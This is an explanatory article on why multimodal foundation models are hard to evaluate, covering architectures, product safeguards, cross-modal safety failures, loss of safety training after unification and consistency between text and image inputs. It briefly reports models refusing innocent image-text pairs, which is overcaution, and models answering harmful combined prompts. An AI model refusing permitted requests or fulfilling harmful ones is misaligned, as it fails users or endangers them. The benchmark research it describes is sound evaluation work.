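# Why multimodal foundation models are hard to evaluate: combined modules, rapid releases and evaluations that go out of date

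## What are multimodal foundation models made of, and what are they evaluated for?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, so the same model can translate, write programs or answer questions about a document. A multimodal foundation model takes in or produces more than one modality, or kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video. Most of the well-known AI models of late 2026 are multimodal foundation models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable accept pictures along with text, and Google's Gemini Omni Flash turns text, pictures, sound or video into new video with a soundtrack.

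Multimodal foundation models are hard to evaluate because their parts can behave differently together than tests of each part would suggest, and because developers replace the models within months or weeks, sometimes before anyone has finished testing the whole system. Both problems depend on how developers put the models together and on the purpose of the evaluation.

### From a photo and a spoken question to an answer

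A traveller photographs the timetable at a bus stop and asks their phone aloud when the last bus leaves on a Sunday. There are three main ways to get from the photo and the recorded question to an answer, and they differ in how much of the image and sound reaches the part of the system that works out the reply.

In a pipeline, separate models pass text to one another. A speech recogniser transcribes the question, and an image model writes out or describes the timetable. A language model, which handles only text, composes a reply from both texts, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. Each of these models is a module, a part of the system that is built or trained separately. Developers still offer such modules on their own. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of documents about its models, includes entries from 2026 for transcription and text-to-speech models, alongside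 entries for image, video and music models.

A pipeline is easy to inspect because its modules pass readable text to one another, so an evaluator can find the module that made the mistake. But any information a module leaves out of its text is lost to the modules after it. If the image model skips a footnote about school holidays, the language model cannot recover it. The language model also receives only the words from the traveller's speech.

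The usual alternative joins a language model to an encoder, a network that turns an image or a stretch of sound into lists of numbers. A language model works internally on lists of numbers too, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into the same form, so the timetable enters the language model as a series of image tokens alongside the words of the question, with no written description in between. *HEMM* (Liang, Goindani and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 11 multimodal models, describes how to reduce the training this takes by freezing a finished encoder and a finished language model and training only the connection. In MiniGPT-4, that connection consists of linear layers, which are among the simplest components of a neural network.

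The Gemma 4 family, whose weights (or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, shows how the modules compare in size. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the largest model has 30.7 billion parameters and an image encoder of about 550 million. It doesn't accept sound, so the traveller's request would have to go to a smaller model such as E4B, which has an image encoder of about 150 million parameters and a sound encoder of about 300 million. Whoever runs the model also chooses how many tokens an image may take up, from 70 to 1,120. Google DeepMind recommends the higher settings for small print, so whether Gemma can read the timetable depends partly on this setting and not only on the weights.

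One model in the family has no encoders. Simple linear layers feed raw image patches and the raw sound wave directly into the language model. Google DeepMind calls this model "12B Unified", although it produces only text and researchers more often use "unified model" for a single model that both interprets and generates more than one modality.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, give that idea a formal definition. Let $T_U$ be the set of understanding tasks, such as answering a question about a photo, and $T_G$ the set of generation tasks, such as drawing or editing a picture. A model that supports a set of tasks $I$ then counts as unified if

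$$I \cap T_U \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad I \cap T_G \neq \varnothing$$

that is, if $I$ has at least one task in common with each of the two sets. A model that can only answer questions about pictures does not qualify, and neither does one that can only draw them. One task of each sort is enough.

The formula counts tasks and sets no condition on architecture, which varies a lot. Among the models Peng and colleagues list, Emu3 and Chameleon turn every modality into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can generate a picture one token at a time, as they would a sentence. Janus-Pro keeps separate visual paths for understanding and generation because the two tasks interfere with each other. Show-o2 adds diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. All of these models handle pictures and text. A unified model that also handled sound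 would take in the traveller's photo and voice together, and could answer in speech or by returning the photographed timetable with the right line circled.

Outsiders mostly cannot tell which construction the leading commercial models use. This was already true in 2024, when Liang and colleagues compared 11 models. Six had a trained connection between frozen parts and three had parts trained jointly, but the entry was blank for the two commercial models, GPT-4V and Gemini. The system cards of 2026 add little. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the training section covers data sources, data cleaning and later fine-tuning, and its only information about modalities is that the model outputs only text. The same section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and how the model learns to reason, but not how images enter the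 model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) describes the model's architecture in one sentence, as a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) with native support for text, image, video and audio input. It also describes the model as a combination of Gemini and the company's generative media models, which could mean one network trained on everything or several networks joined together. For the architecture of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a physical-reasoning model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the older model's card. Outside evaluators often start without knowing how many modules a model has or which ones changed since the last version.

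### The model and the product

The traveller uses a model through an app, whose operator has added other components around the model. A router may send the request to one of several models. A system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, is placed before the question. Filters, usually smaller models trained to classify content, check the request and the draft reply. The model may call tools, such as a web search to check whether the timetable is still in force. If the output is an image or a video, another component may add a watermark. Any of these can change what the traveller gets, even when the model's weights stay the same.

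Anthropic's models are the clearest example. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted organisations and has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

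When one of Fable 5.1's filters is triggered, it can end the conversation or hand it to a less capable model. Anthropic repeated its automated test of behaviour on this complete system, with Claude Opus 4.8 taking over after cybersecurity blocks and Claude Opus 5 after blocks in biology and AI research. Several scores got slightly worse because the substitute sometimes behaved worse than Fable, an effect that testing the weights alone could not have revealed. The safeguard may well still be worth having, because the substitute is also less able to help with anything seriously harmful.

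Developers differ in whether they test a model alone or with its safeguards, and a single document can include both kinds of test. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on GPT-6 Astra without the surrounding safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. It cautions that its results on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) cover only one layer of protection. It ran its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without filters, which suits a model that people download because filters on the developer's servers do not apply to downloaded copies.

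A product can also offer fewer abilities than the model behind it. Gemini Omni Flash can change what a person says in a video, but Google DeepMind restricted that function at launch while it studied how to offer it safely. The model's card lists audio as an input, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, the documentation for a version offered to developers, lists it as unsupported.

A developer can also fix a problem in one product without fixing the model itself. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, had largely dealt with the problem. A company that connects its own app to the same model writes its own system prompt, so it may not get the fix.

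A single model can exist in several versions. During development, its maker saves checkpoints, each a state of the model at one point in time, which may differ from the released version. The maker may also keep variants. Anthropic, for example, keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and gives external evaluators a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Unless otherwise stated, Anthropic's published results come from the final checkpoint.

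A model can change after release. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from the scores it published at launch. New version numbers also arrive quickly. Google DeepMind dates its model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash to 21 July, 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September. A score for "Gemini Flash" therefore means little without the version, date and configuration.

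### Kinds of evaluation and the decisions behind them

Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) define evaluation broadly in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, as the empirical assessment of a system's components, capabilities, behaviour and impact. No single method can cover all of these, and the methods work on very different timescales.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI's image tests for GPT-6 Astra, for example, pair pictures with text to make requests that the model should not fulfil, and measure the share of safe responses. Benchmarks are fast to run. The common test set of Liang and colleagues had 2,800 items, and each took between 0.1 and 63.7 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a full run would take between about five minutes and two days, or less with more processors. Writing a good benchmark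 takes longer, often months. Peng and colleagues produced their 2,939 malicious requests by reorganising older data sets and having language models draft new material, which people then rewrote before settling doubtful labels.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. The testers Weidinger and colleagues describe adapted their approach to the model's answers during a conversation, and so found failures specific to that model. This usually takes days to weeks. AI models now do part of the work. Anthropic had AI investigators carry out about 4,100 investigations of each model in its main automated test. That is far more than a human team could manage in the same time, though the company lists blind spots, including very long sessions and languages other than English.

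Some questions need a study with human users. If the assistant gives the wrong departure time, for example, the traveller might notice the error or might miss the bus. Weidinger and colleagues point out that testing the model in isolation cannot show whether a false answer misinforms anyone. Researchers have to recruit participants and often need ethical approval first, so it is realistic to allow weeks to months for such a study.

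Monitoring after release lasts as long as the product is in use. It may reveal common faults within hours but take months to reveal rare ones. OpenAI, for example, monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers run it with tools. This kind of monitoring covers real users making real requests, so any harm is also real. Weidinger and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then it is hard to change.

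In each case, the evaluation is worth the time because somebody has to make a decision based on it. Weidinger and colleagues separate development evaluations, which developers use to track how a model's checkpoints are performing, from assurance evaluations, which inform the decision on public release and use prompts the developers have not seen. Some evaluations lead directly to a decision. Anthropic concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Based on that judgment, it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

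Other people need different evidence because they face different decisions. A bus company considering buying the assistant should test the product as sold, on blurred photographs of its own timetables. A regulator deciding whether to permit the release of downloadable weights needs results without filters, since users can leave the filters off. The traveller only has to decide whether to trust one answer, and a high average score is weak evidence for that answer if the errors are concentrated in Sunday timetables.

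Evaluation results also need to be available when people decide whether to use a model. When Google DeepMind published the model card for Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026, it held back the results on video generation and editing until it offered the model to developers and business customers, so anyone who adopted the model before then had to decide without those results.

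## Why can the parts not be tested separately and the results added up?

The question "Should I drink this?" and a photo of a bottle of bleach are each harmless on their own. If someone sends both to an assistant and it answers yes, they could end up in hospital. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 prompts of this kind, each pairing a short text with a photo, whose full unsafe meaning appears only in combination. An evaluator who tested the assistant on the text alone and then on the photo alone would find nothing wrong.

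The bleach prompt is an example of a cross-modal interaction, a joint effect of two modalities on the output that cannot be written as the sum of their separate effects. A second question and a second photo make this easier to see. Suppose the user has just cut up raw chicken and asks, "Can I disinfect the chopping board with this?" Diluted bleach will disinfect the board, but plain water will leave bacteria behind. The table shows what happens if the assistant says yes.

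| | Photo of drinking water | Photo of bleach |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I drink this?" | Safe | Dangerous |
| "Can I disinfect the chopping board with this?" | Dangerous | Safe |

If the four combinations are equally common, someone who knows only the question or only the photo has a fifty-fifty chance of guessing correctly whether a yes is dangerous, while someone who knows both can always tell.

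Information theory can put numbers on this. Let $X_1$ be the question, $X_2$ the photo and $Y$ whether a yes is dangerous. The quantity $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is the number of bits of uncertainty about $Y$ that disappear once both inputs are known. It splits into four terms:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{redundancy} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergy}$$

Redundancy is information that either input provides by itself. The two unique terms are information that only the question or only the photo provides, and synergy is information that only the two together provide. Each input alone provides the redundancy plus its own unique term.

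In the table, $Y$ starts out as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. The question alone leaves that uncertainty unchanged, so it carries $1-1=0$ bits of information about $Y$. The photo alone also carries 0 bits, so adding the two separate results gives 0. The question and photo together leave no uncertainty, so the pair carries $1-0=1$ bit. None of the four terms can be negative, so the redundancy and both unique terms must be zero and the whole bit is synergy. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or".

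Most real cases are less extreme. If the second question were "Can I recycle this bottle?", only one of the four combinations would be dangerous. Each input would then carry about 0.31 bits and the pair 0.81, so the sum would be about 0.19 bits too low. The sum can also be too high. If the user types the word "bleach" and also sends the photo, both inputs carry the same information and the sum counts it twice. Röttger and colleagues found that most earlier safety tests for image-reading models were closer to this redundant case. The text was already unsafe and the image only added emphasis, so a model could refuse without using the image.

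Theorists still disagree about how to measure redundancy in general, and the safety studies below do not report bits. The formula is useful mainly for deciding what a test needs to contain. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, made it a condition for their test items that the risk of an image $V$ and a text $T$ together differ from the sum of the separate risks:

$$\text{Risk}(V,T) \neq \text{Risk}(V) + \text{Risk}(T)$$

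### Both parts right, the whole wrong

Current evidence suggests that models struggle with such pairs, though a better model might not, and separate tests would then do little harm. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) had people grade the image, the text and the combination in 8,187 pairs of real photos and texts as safe, borderline or unsafe, then gave 17 models the same task. Models were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when two safe parts made an unsafe pair. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%.

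Palaskar and colleagues also found that in 34% of the wrong verdicts on image-text pairs, the model classified both the image and the text correctly when given each separately. Tests of the parts alone would have missed these failures.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, looked for the point at which safety judgements go wrong. They made 60 pairs of images that are identical except for one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in only one of them. They asked three open models whether a request was safe given the image, and separately whether the changed detail was there ("Is the traffic light red?"). Depending on the model, the answers about the detail were right for both images in 48 to 51 pairs, but the safety verdicts were right for both in only 15 to 28. The models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, and in 61 of those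 cases they had identified the hazard.

This is a small test with forced yes-or-no answers, so the exact share is only a rough estimate. But Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they read 200 failed free-text answers from one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Of these answers, 37% ignored the risky part of the image, and the other 63% responded to it without drawing any conclusion about safety. Half of these failures came from SIUO ("safe inputs but unsafe output"), a set of 167 harmless images paired with harmless texts that become unsafe together. In both studies, a test of image recognition would have missed most of the failures.

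### Two modules that are each right 90% of the time

Module scores do not determine the system score, even when there is no synergy. In the bus stop example, suppose that out of 100 travellers, the image model reads the timetable correctly for 90 and the speech recogniser gets the question right for 90. The system needs both to answer correctly.

If the two modules fail for the same ten people, perhaps because their stop is dark and next to a noisy road, 90 travellers get the right answer. If they fail for different people, 20 travellers lose out and only 80 get it. If the failures are independent, the figure is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, or 81 travellers. In general, for modules with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

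$$p_1 + p_2 - 1 \;\le\; p_{\text{system}} \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

as long as the left side is not below zero. The range widens quickly. Five modules at 90% give a system that is right between 50% and 90% of the time. To find out where in the range a system lies, somebody has to run all the modules on the same requests and record which ones fail together.

Even the lower limit of 80% holds only if the system is right whenever both modules are. The 34% figure from Palaskar and colleagues shows that this is not always true, so a real system may score below that limit.

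With safety filters the calculation is reversed, because harmful content gets through only if every filter misses it. Two filters that each catch 90% will together let through between 0% and 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. A text filter and an image filter both miss the bleach prompt, because each receives something harmless. For prompts of this kind the overlap is complete, so the second filter adds no protection, even though the pair looks like a strong defence when each filter is tested separately.

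### 225 pairings, and more

Testing every combination of modalities directly would show how the parts work together, but it would take many prompts. If a model handles text, images, sound and video, its input can contain one or more of the four, which gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ possible combinations. The output also has 15, so there are $15 \times 15 = 225$ pairings. At 100 prompts per pairing, testing a single language would take 22,500 prompts.

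A product doesn't have to support every pairing of inputs and outputs. A model that takes text and images and returns only text has three pairings. Gemini Omni Flash accepts all four modalities and returns video with a soundtrack, so it has up to 15.

But 225 is an undercount, because it treats one input image and two input images as the same. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests them separately. It turns each of 781 descriptions of a harmful image into four tasks: making the image from text, editing an existing picture, combining two pictures and working through a series of edits. It also turns each of 1,226 descriptions of harmful text into three tasks, with the request given in text, in an image or in both. This makes 6,802 cases, and those based on the same description have the same intended harm but differ in how the model is asked to produce it.

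GPT-5 produced harmful images in 26.4% of text-only cases, 29.0% of single edits, 31.3% of series of edits and 34.8% of cases with two pictures. In the count above, single edits and two-picture requests belong to the same pairing (text and image in, image out), though their rates differ by almost six percentage points. More inputs don't always mean more risk, however. Gemini 2.5's rate was 43.5% with two pictures and 44.0% with text alone, and its highest rate, 53.9%, came from series of edits.

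Harmful text was rarer, at 5.5% to 12.7% for GPT-5 and 26.5% to 36.4% for Gemini 2.5. Part of the difference between text and images may come from the content, since the two sets of tasks had different targets. Lee and colleagues also used two different Gemini models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for images and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text.

The user's location can matter too. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, limited the first full version of its AILuminate safety benchmark to text. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes that version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard in single exchanges, and lists multimodal tests as future work. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes a follow-up pilot of over 7,000 prompts with text and images, which builds on the method of Röttger and colleagues.

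The 6,448 prompts in *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), collected with partners in six Asia-Pacific countries, appear to come from that pilot. One pairs a photo of a clock with the question of whether to give it as a present. In most places the answer hardly matters, but in Chinese-speaking cultures the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost like the phrase for attending a funeral, so yes is bad advice. The right answer depends on the text, the image and the country together, so a test that varied only two of them could miss the problem.

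### Does safety training survive unification?

Developers usually build a unified model on top of an existing language model, which may already have learnt to refuse harmful requests. Peng and colleagues tested whether unified models refuse them too. They ran their 2,939 malicious requests on 16 models, which included language models, models that read images but only write text, and unified models. The requests cover seven types of task. Four are questions about an image, with the harm in the text, the image, both or only the combination. The other three ask for harmful text, a harmful picture or a harmful edit.

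A judge model, an AI model that scores the outputs of other models, assessed each response twice. For intrinsic safety, it received only the response and checked for content that is harmful whatever the request, such as gore. For contextual safety, it also received a summary of what the user wanted. An instruction to disconnect a wire, for example, may look harmless on its own but be dangerous if the wire belongs to high-voltage equipment. A response counted as safe only if it passed both checks, so the scoring also accounts for interactions between request and response.

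The two verdicts are also a real example of overlapping errors. When Peng and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 2,939 responses, it was wrong 163 times on context and 185 times on intrinsic safety. From those two totals alone, the number of responses with both verdicts right could be anything from 2,591 to 2,754. The actual number was 2,646, because both verdicts were wrong on 55 responses.

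Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with safety training, responded safely to 98.1% of the requests for harmful text. The rate was lower for three unified models derived from it, at 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for Bagel.

To look for a cause, Peng and colleagues examined the first token of each reply, where refusals normally begin, on 630 harmful prompts. The original language model put 94.2% of its probability on tokens that lead into a refusal, compared with 17.3% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for Bagel. The prompts contained no images, so poor image recognition cannot explain the drop. Something in the additional training had made the models less likely to refuse.

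Another of their comparisons is weaker than it looks. They compared Janus-Pro, a unified model that was safe on 63.5% of requests for harmful text, with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, an image-reading model that reached 97.8%. But Janus-Pro's developers built it on a language model without safety training, so it had little safety to lose. DeepSeek-VL-Base, which has a similar foundation and no safety training, scored 64.8%, almost the same as Janus-Pro.

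The size of the loss also depends on the prompts. When Peng and colleagues asked for harmful text, Qwen2.5-VL, an image reader from the same family as Bagel's ancestor, was safe 98.7% of the time, nearly twice Bagel's rate. The gap was much smaller in the UniSAFE tests, where Qwen2.5-VL produced harmful text in 48.7% of cases and Bagel in 54.5%. Lee and colleagues had embedded the harmful element in ordinary-looking requests so that crude refusals would not end the test. Ordinary safety training probably gave little protection against such requests, so unification could not reduce it much.

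There is good evidence for Peng and colleagues' main conclusion that a language model's safety training does not reliably persist after unification. It is less clear that unification itself is the cause, because the developers of these models changed the architecture, training data and training objectives at once. None of the studies includes a model that had the same amount of additional training without becoming unified.

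### Safe by accident

A model can also give few harmful answers because it has not understood the questions. Röttger and colleagues gave their 400 prompts to ten models in August 2024 and had at least two people label each of the 4,000 responses. They counted a response as unsafe only if it supported the dangerous act. They then divided the safe responses into those that recognised the danger ("safe by design") and those that did not ("safe by accident"). A response that describes the photo without answering, or asks what the user means when the prompt is clear, is safe by accident.

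The least safe model, xGen-MM, gave unsafe responses to 14.0% of the prompts, and 54.0% of its responses were safe by accident. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 7.3% and 53.0%. Qwen2-VL recognised the danger in about 40% of the prompts, although its unsafe response rate alone would suggest that it handled nearly 93% well. Röttger and colleagues warned that a model of this kind could become less safe if it became slightly more capable.

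Later results fit that warning. Lee and colleagues rated refusals 0, harmless answers 1 and harmful answers 2 or 3. On requests given as images, the unified model Show-o gave no harmful answers and had an average rating of 1.00, so it almost never refused. Its successor, Show-o2, gave harmful answers to 13.2% of these requests. On text-only requests, the rate rose from 15.5% to 54.1%. The developers had also replaced the underlying language model, so better understanding is not the only possible explanation. Still, a better module can make the whole system less safe, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to add up module scores.

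The scores of Peng and colleagues have a related gap. On questions where only the combination was unsafe, they counted 92.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers as safe, but the model explicitly refused only 0.6% of the time. The other safe answers may have included both sensible warnings and misunderstandings, and the label for a harmless answer doesn't distinguish between them.

A model can also get a good safety score by refusing too much. Liu and colleagues therefore included pairs in which the image shows that alarming words are innocent, for example because the picture comes from a game. Qwen3-VL-8B had the best safety score of their 16 models, 70.3%, but the worst score on these innocent pairs, 63.1%. Ovis2.5-9B had the lowest safety score, 36.2%, but answered 90.0% of the innocent pairs properly. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to doing well on both, with 66.6% on safety and 93.4% on the innocent pairs.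 Most of CSR-Bench's 7,405 pairs test whether misleading text can override what is in the picture, and on those even Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 51.3%.

### Would one jointly trained model solve the problem?

A developer could reply that these problems come from joining separate modules, and that a single network trained on all modalities from the start has no module scores to add up. This is partly right. Such a network need not lose the footnote on the timetable, and it can learn from examples in which text and image belong together.

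But the bleach table lists only inputs and correct answers, so it would be the same for any architecture. The model needs both the question and the photo to answer correctly, no matter how the developer trained it, so an evaluator has to present them together to find out whether the model uses them properly.

Models with a similar design can also behave very differently. Chameleon and Emu3 both handle images as tokens, but in tests by Peng and colleagues, Chameleon was safe on 99.8% of requests for harmful text and Emu3 on 17.3%. Chameleon had safety training and Emu3 did not, which probably matters far more than their shared architecture. Chameleon's high safety score came with the lowest usefulness score of any model on questions about images.

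A single model can behave differently depending on what it produces. Tar-1.5B refused about half of the requests for harmful text but none of the requests for harmful pictures. Six other open unified models also refused none of the picture requests. Peng and colleagues attribute the lack of picture refusals to the separate process these models use to generate images, which makes refusal difficult. Evaluators could not have predicted the picture results from the text results.

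Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced the failure further inside the network. They copied internal states from a run with a safe image into a run with an unsafe version of the same image and recorded when the verdict changed. In the early layers, the information that determined the verdict was in the image tokens for the altered region. In the middle layers it had moved to the text after the image, and later to the last token before the answer. When a model identified a hazard but judged the image safe, the information had not passed from the image to the text. This happened in the language model's layers, after the encoder, so removing the encoder would not obviously fix it.

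In the same experiments, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards by making the text draw more strongly on the relevant image tokens, while the best of four other methods recovered 18. Joint training might teach a model to draw on those tokens without this intervention. How much it would help is unknown, because none of these studies compared an assembled model with a jointly trained one using the same training data.

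### From open models to commercial products

Much of this evidence comes from open models, whose weights researchers can download and examine. The failure rates do not apply to commercial products. Röttger and colleagues tested ten models, and the three commercial ones gave unsafe responses to at most 1.0% of the prompts, compared with 2.5% to 14.0% for the open ones. Peng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was safe 87.2% of the time across all seven of their task types, compared with 67.9% for Tar-7B and 53.1% for Bagel, which are both open models.

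The difficulty with combinations persists in newer models. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 74.6 out of 100 on Palaskar and colleagues' pairs, while human annotators scored 91. F1 penalises both missed hazards and false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on Liu and colleagues' cross-modal safety items.

Results from open models are a poor guide to which tasks are the most dangerous, though. OmniGen2, an open model, produced harmful pictures in 55.8% of Lee and colleagues' text-only cases and in 26.1% of those with two input pictures. GPT-5 produced them more often in the cases with two input pictures. OmniGen2 may simply have been bad at combining pictures, which would make it safer on that task only by accident. An evaluator who used its results to decide what to test first in GPT-5 would have started with the less dangerous task.

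Filters complicate the comparison too, because researchers usually run open models without them. Lee and colleagues found that when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused to make a picture, the surrounding system had always blocked the request. For text, GPT-5's refusals came mostly from the model itself and Gemini's mostly from the system. The commercial results also come from older models. The newest in any of these studies is Gemini 3 Pro, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

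## Does a result obtained with text hold when the same content comes as an image or as speech?

Testing a model with text is easier than testing it with images or speech. Large collections of written questions with known answers already exist, and anyone can reword or translate a written question in seconds, while a new photo or recording takes longer to make and check. An evaluator facing up to 225 pairings of inputs and outputs would save most of the work by testing only in text and assuming that the model does equally well with images and speech.

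Suppose an evaluator types out the bus timetable, and the assistant correctly answers 95 of 100 typed questions about it. But the traveller sends a photo of the timetable and asks questions aloud. The 95% result holds for these inputs only if the typed version contains everything relevant in the photo and the recording, the model extracts that content correctly, and it reasons from images and sound as well as it does from text.

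Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* that, besides words, speech carries tone, emotion and background sounds, which a transcript partly or entirely loses. "I'm fine" means something different in a shaking voice, and a text test cannot show whether a model detects the difference. Typing out a printed page loses much less, so researchers can give a model the same question as text and as an image and check whether the answers match, a property called cross-modal consistency.

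### The same question in three forms

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), a benchmark that tests whether models reason equally well from text and from images of text. It includes existing multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and school science, arithmetic word problems, and 150 new puzzles that require solving a system of equations. No model could have seen the puzzles in training, and they are easy to read because they use only digits, five letters and basic operators. The images show sharp black text on a white background.

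Van Sprang and colleagues gave each of 15 models four separate requests per question. In one, the model had to copy out the text in the image. In the other three, it had to answer the question, which was presented as text, as an image or as a mixture, for example with the question in the image and the answer options typed. All three answering prompts included an instruction to reason step by step. The main results include only the questions that the model had copied out with every letter and digit correct.

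They then calculated two rates. The Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) is the share of questions that get the same answer in all three forms, whether or not it is correct:

$$\text{RER} = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer in all three forms}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) covers only questions that the model can solve in some form, and gives the share that it does not solve in every form:

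$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{questions solved in one or two forms}}{\text{questions solved in at least one form}}$$

Here is a made-up set of ten questions.

| Question | Text | Image | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | Right | Right |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 9 | Wrong (answer B) | Wrong (answer B) | Wrong (answer B) |
| 10 | Wrong (answer A) | Wrong (answer C) | Wrong (answer D) |

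The answers agree across all three forms on questions 1 to 6 and question 9, so the RER is 7/10, or 70%. The model answers questions 1 to 8 correctly in at least one form but gets questions 7 and 8 wrong in at least one, so the CFR is 2/8, or 25%. Its accuracy is 70% in every form, so an evaluator who compared only the three averages would conclude that the form made no difference.

In the real experiment, the RER ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.3%. The lowest figures mostly belong to weak models, and a model that guessed at random among four options would give the same answer all three times on only about 6% of questions. The best models' failures are more informative. GPT-5-mini failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it had solved in another. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the arithmetic problems in at least one form but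 only 36.7% in all three.

Most models did best with text, though InternVL3-14B did slightly better with images on three of the four question sets.

Some of this inconsistency is probably unrelated to modality, because a model may also give different answers when asked the same typed question twice. Van Sprang and colleagues turned off random variation where they could, but GPT-5-mini does not have that setting. They also ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and Haiku without its thinking mode, so both models might do better in normal use.

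### From sharp print to photographs

A real photo of a timetable is rarely as clear as the images in REST. Van Sprang and colleagues made a harder version, REST+, by turning each of 1,085 general-knowledge questions into ten images, nine combining three fonts with three resolutions and one in colour. The best model, InternVL3-14B, gave the same answer to the text and all the images for 72.1% of questions, and GPT-5-mini did so for 67.6%. Lower rates than in REST are to be expected, because REST+ compares eleven answers per question instead of three.

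Image resolution mattered even when the model could read the text. Among the questions GPT-5-mini had copied out correctly, it was consistent on 84.0% at 200 dots per inch and 75.1% at 50. The evidence on colour is weaker. Most models did better with red or yellow text than with black, but each colour appeared on only about a sixth of the questions, so the questions in red or yellow may have been easier.

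Van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and that a handwriting font lowered it the most. They suggest that the two results differ because they measured accuracy rather than consistency, and because their handwriting font was further from what models see in training.

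Models have more trouble with pictures of things than with pictures of words. When van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time with a written description and 94.0% with a computer-drawn board, but only 61.5% with a photo of a real board. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which pictures replaced some of the words in a question. Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points with one picture and by around 20 with more. The drop was much smaller when the pictures showed the written word instead of the thing itself. REST used clean images of text, so its results probably understate the problem for ordinary photos.

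### Why does a model that can read the words answer differently?

Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the distance between a model's internal representations of text and images. They tested this on open models with 1,000 photos and their labels, such as a photo of a dog and the word "dog". They averaged the model's internal vectors (lists of numbers) for each photo and each label, then compared their directions using cosine similarity:

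$$\text{sim}(i,t) = \frac{i \cdot t}{\lVert i \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the image vector $i$ and the text vector $t$ point in the same direction, and 0 if they are at right angles. For each photo, the researchers checked whether the most similar label was correct. Models that matched more photos to their labels also tended to have a higher RER.

This is only a correlation, and a more capable model might do better on both measures for some other reason. Van Sprang and colleagues leave open whether bringing the representations closer together would make answers more consistent.

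*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, November 2026) gives a reason for caution. Cho and Park gave three omni models, which take in sound as well as text and images, the same four-option questions with matching evidence as audio or as an image. In each model's internal state just before it answered, they identified three directions that encoded its choice. A simple classifier using the rest of the state predicted whether the audio and image answers would differ, and was right about 64% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two further directions held most of this information.

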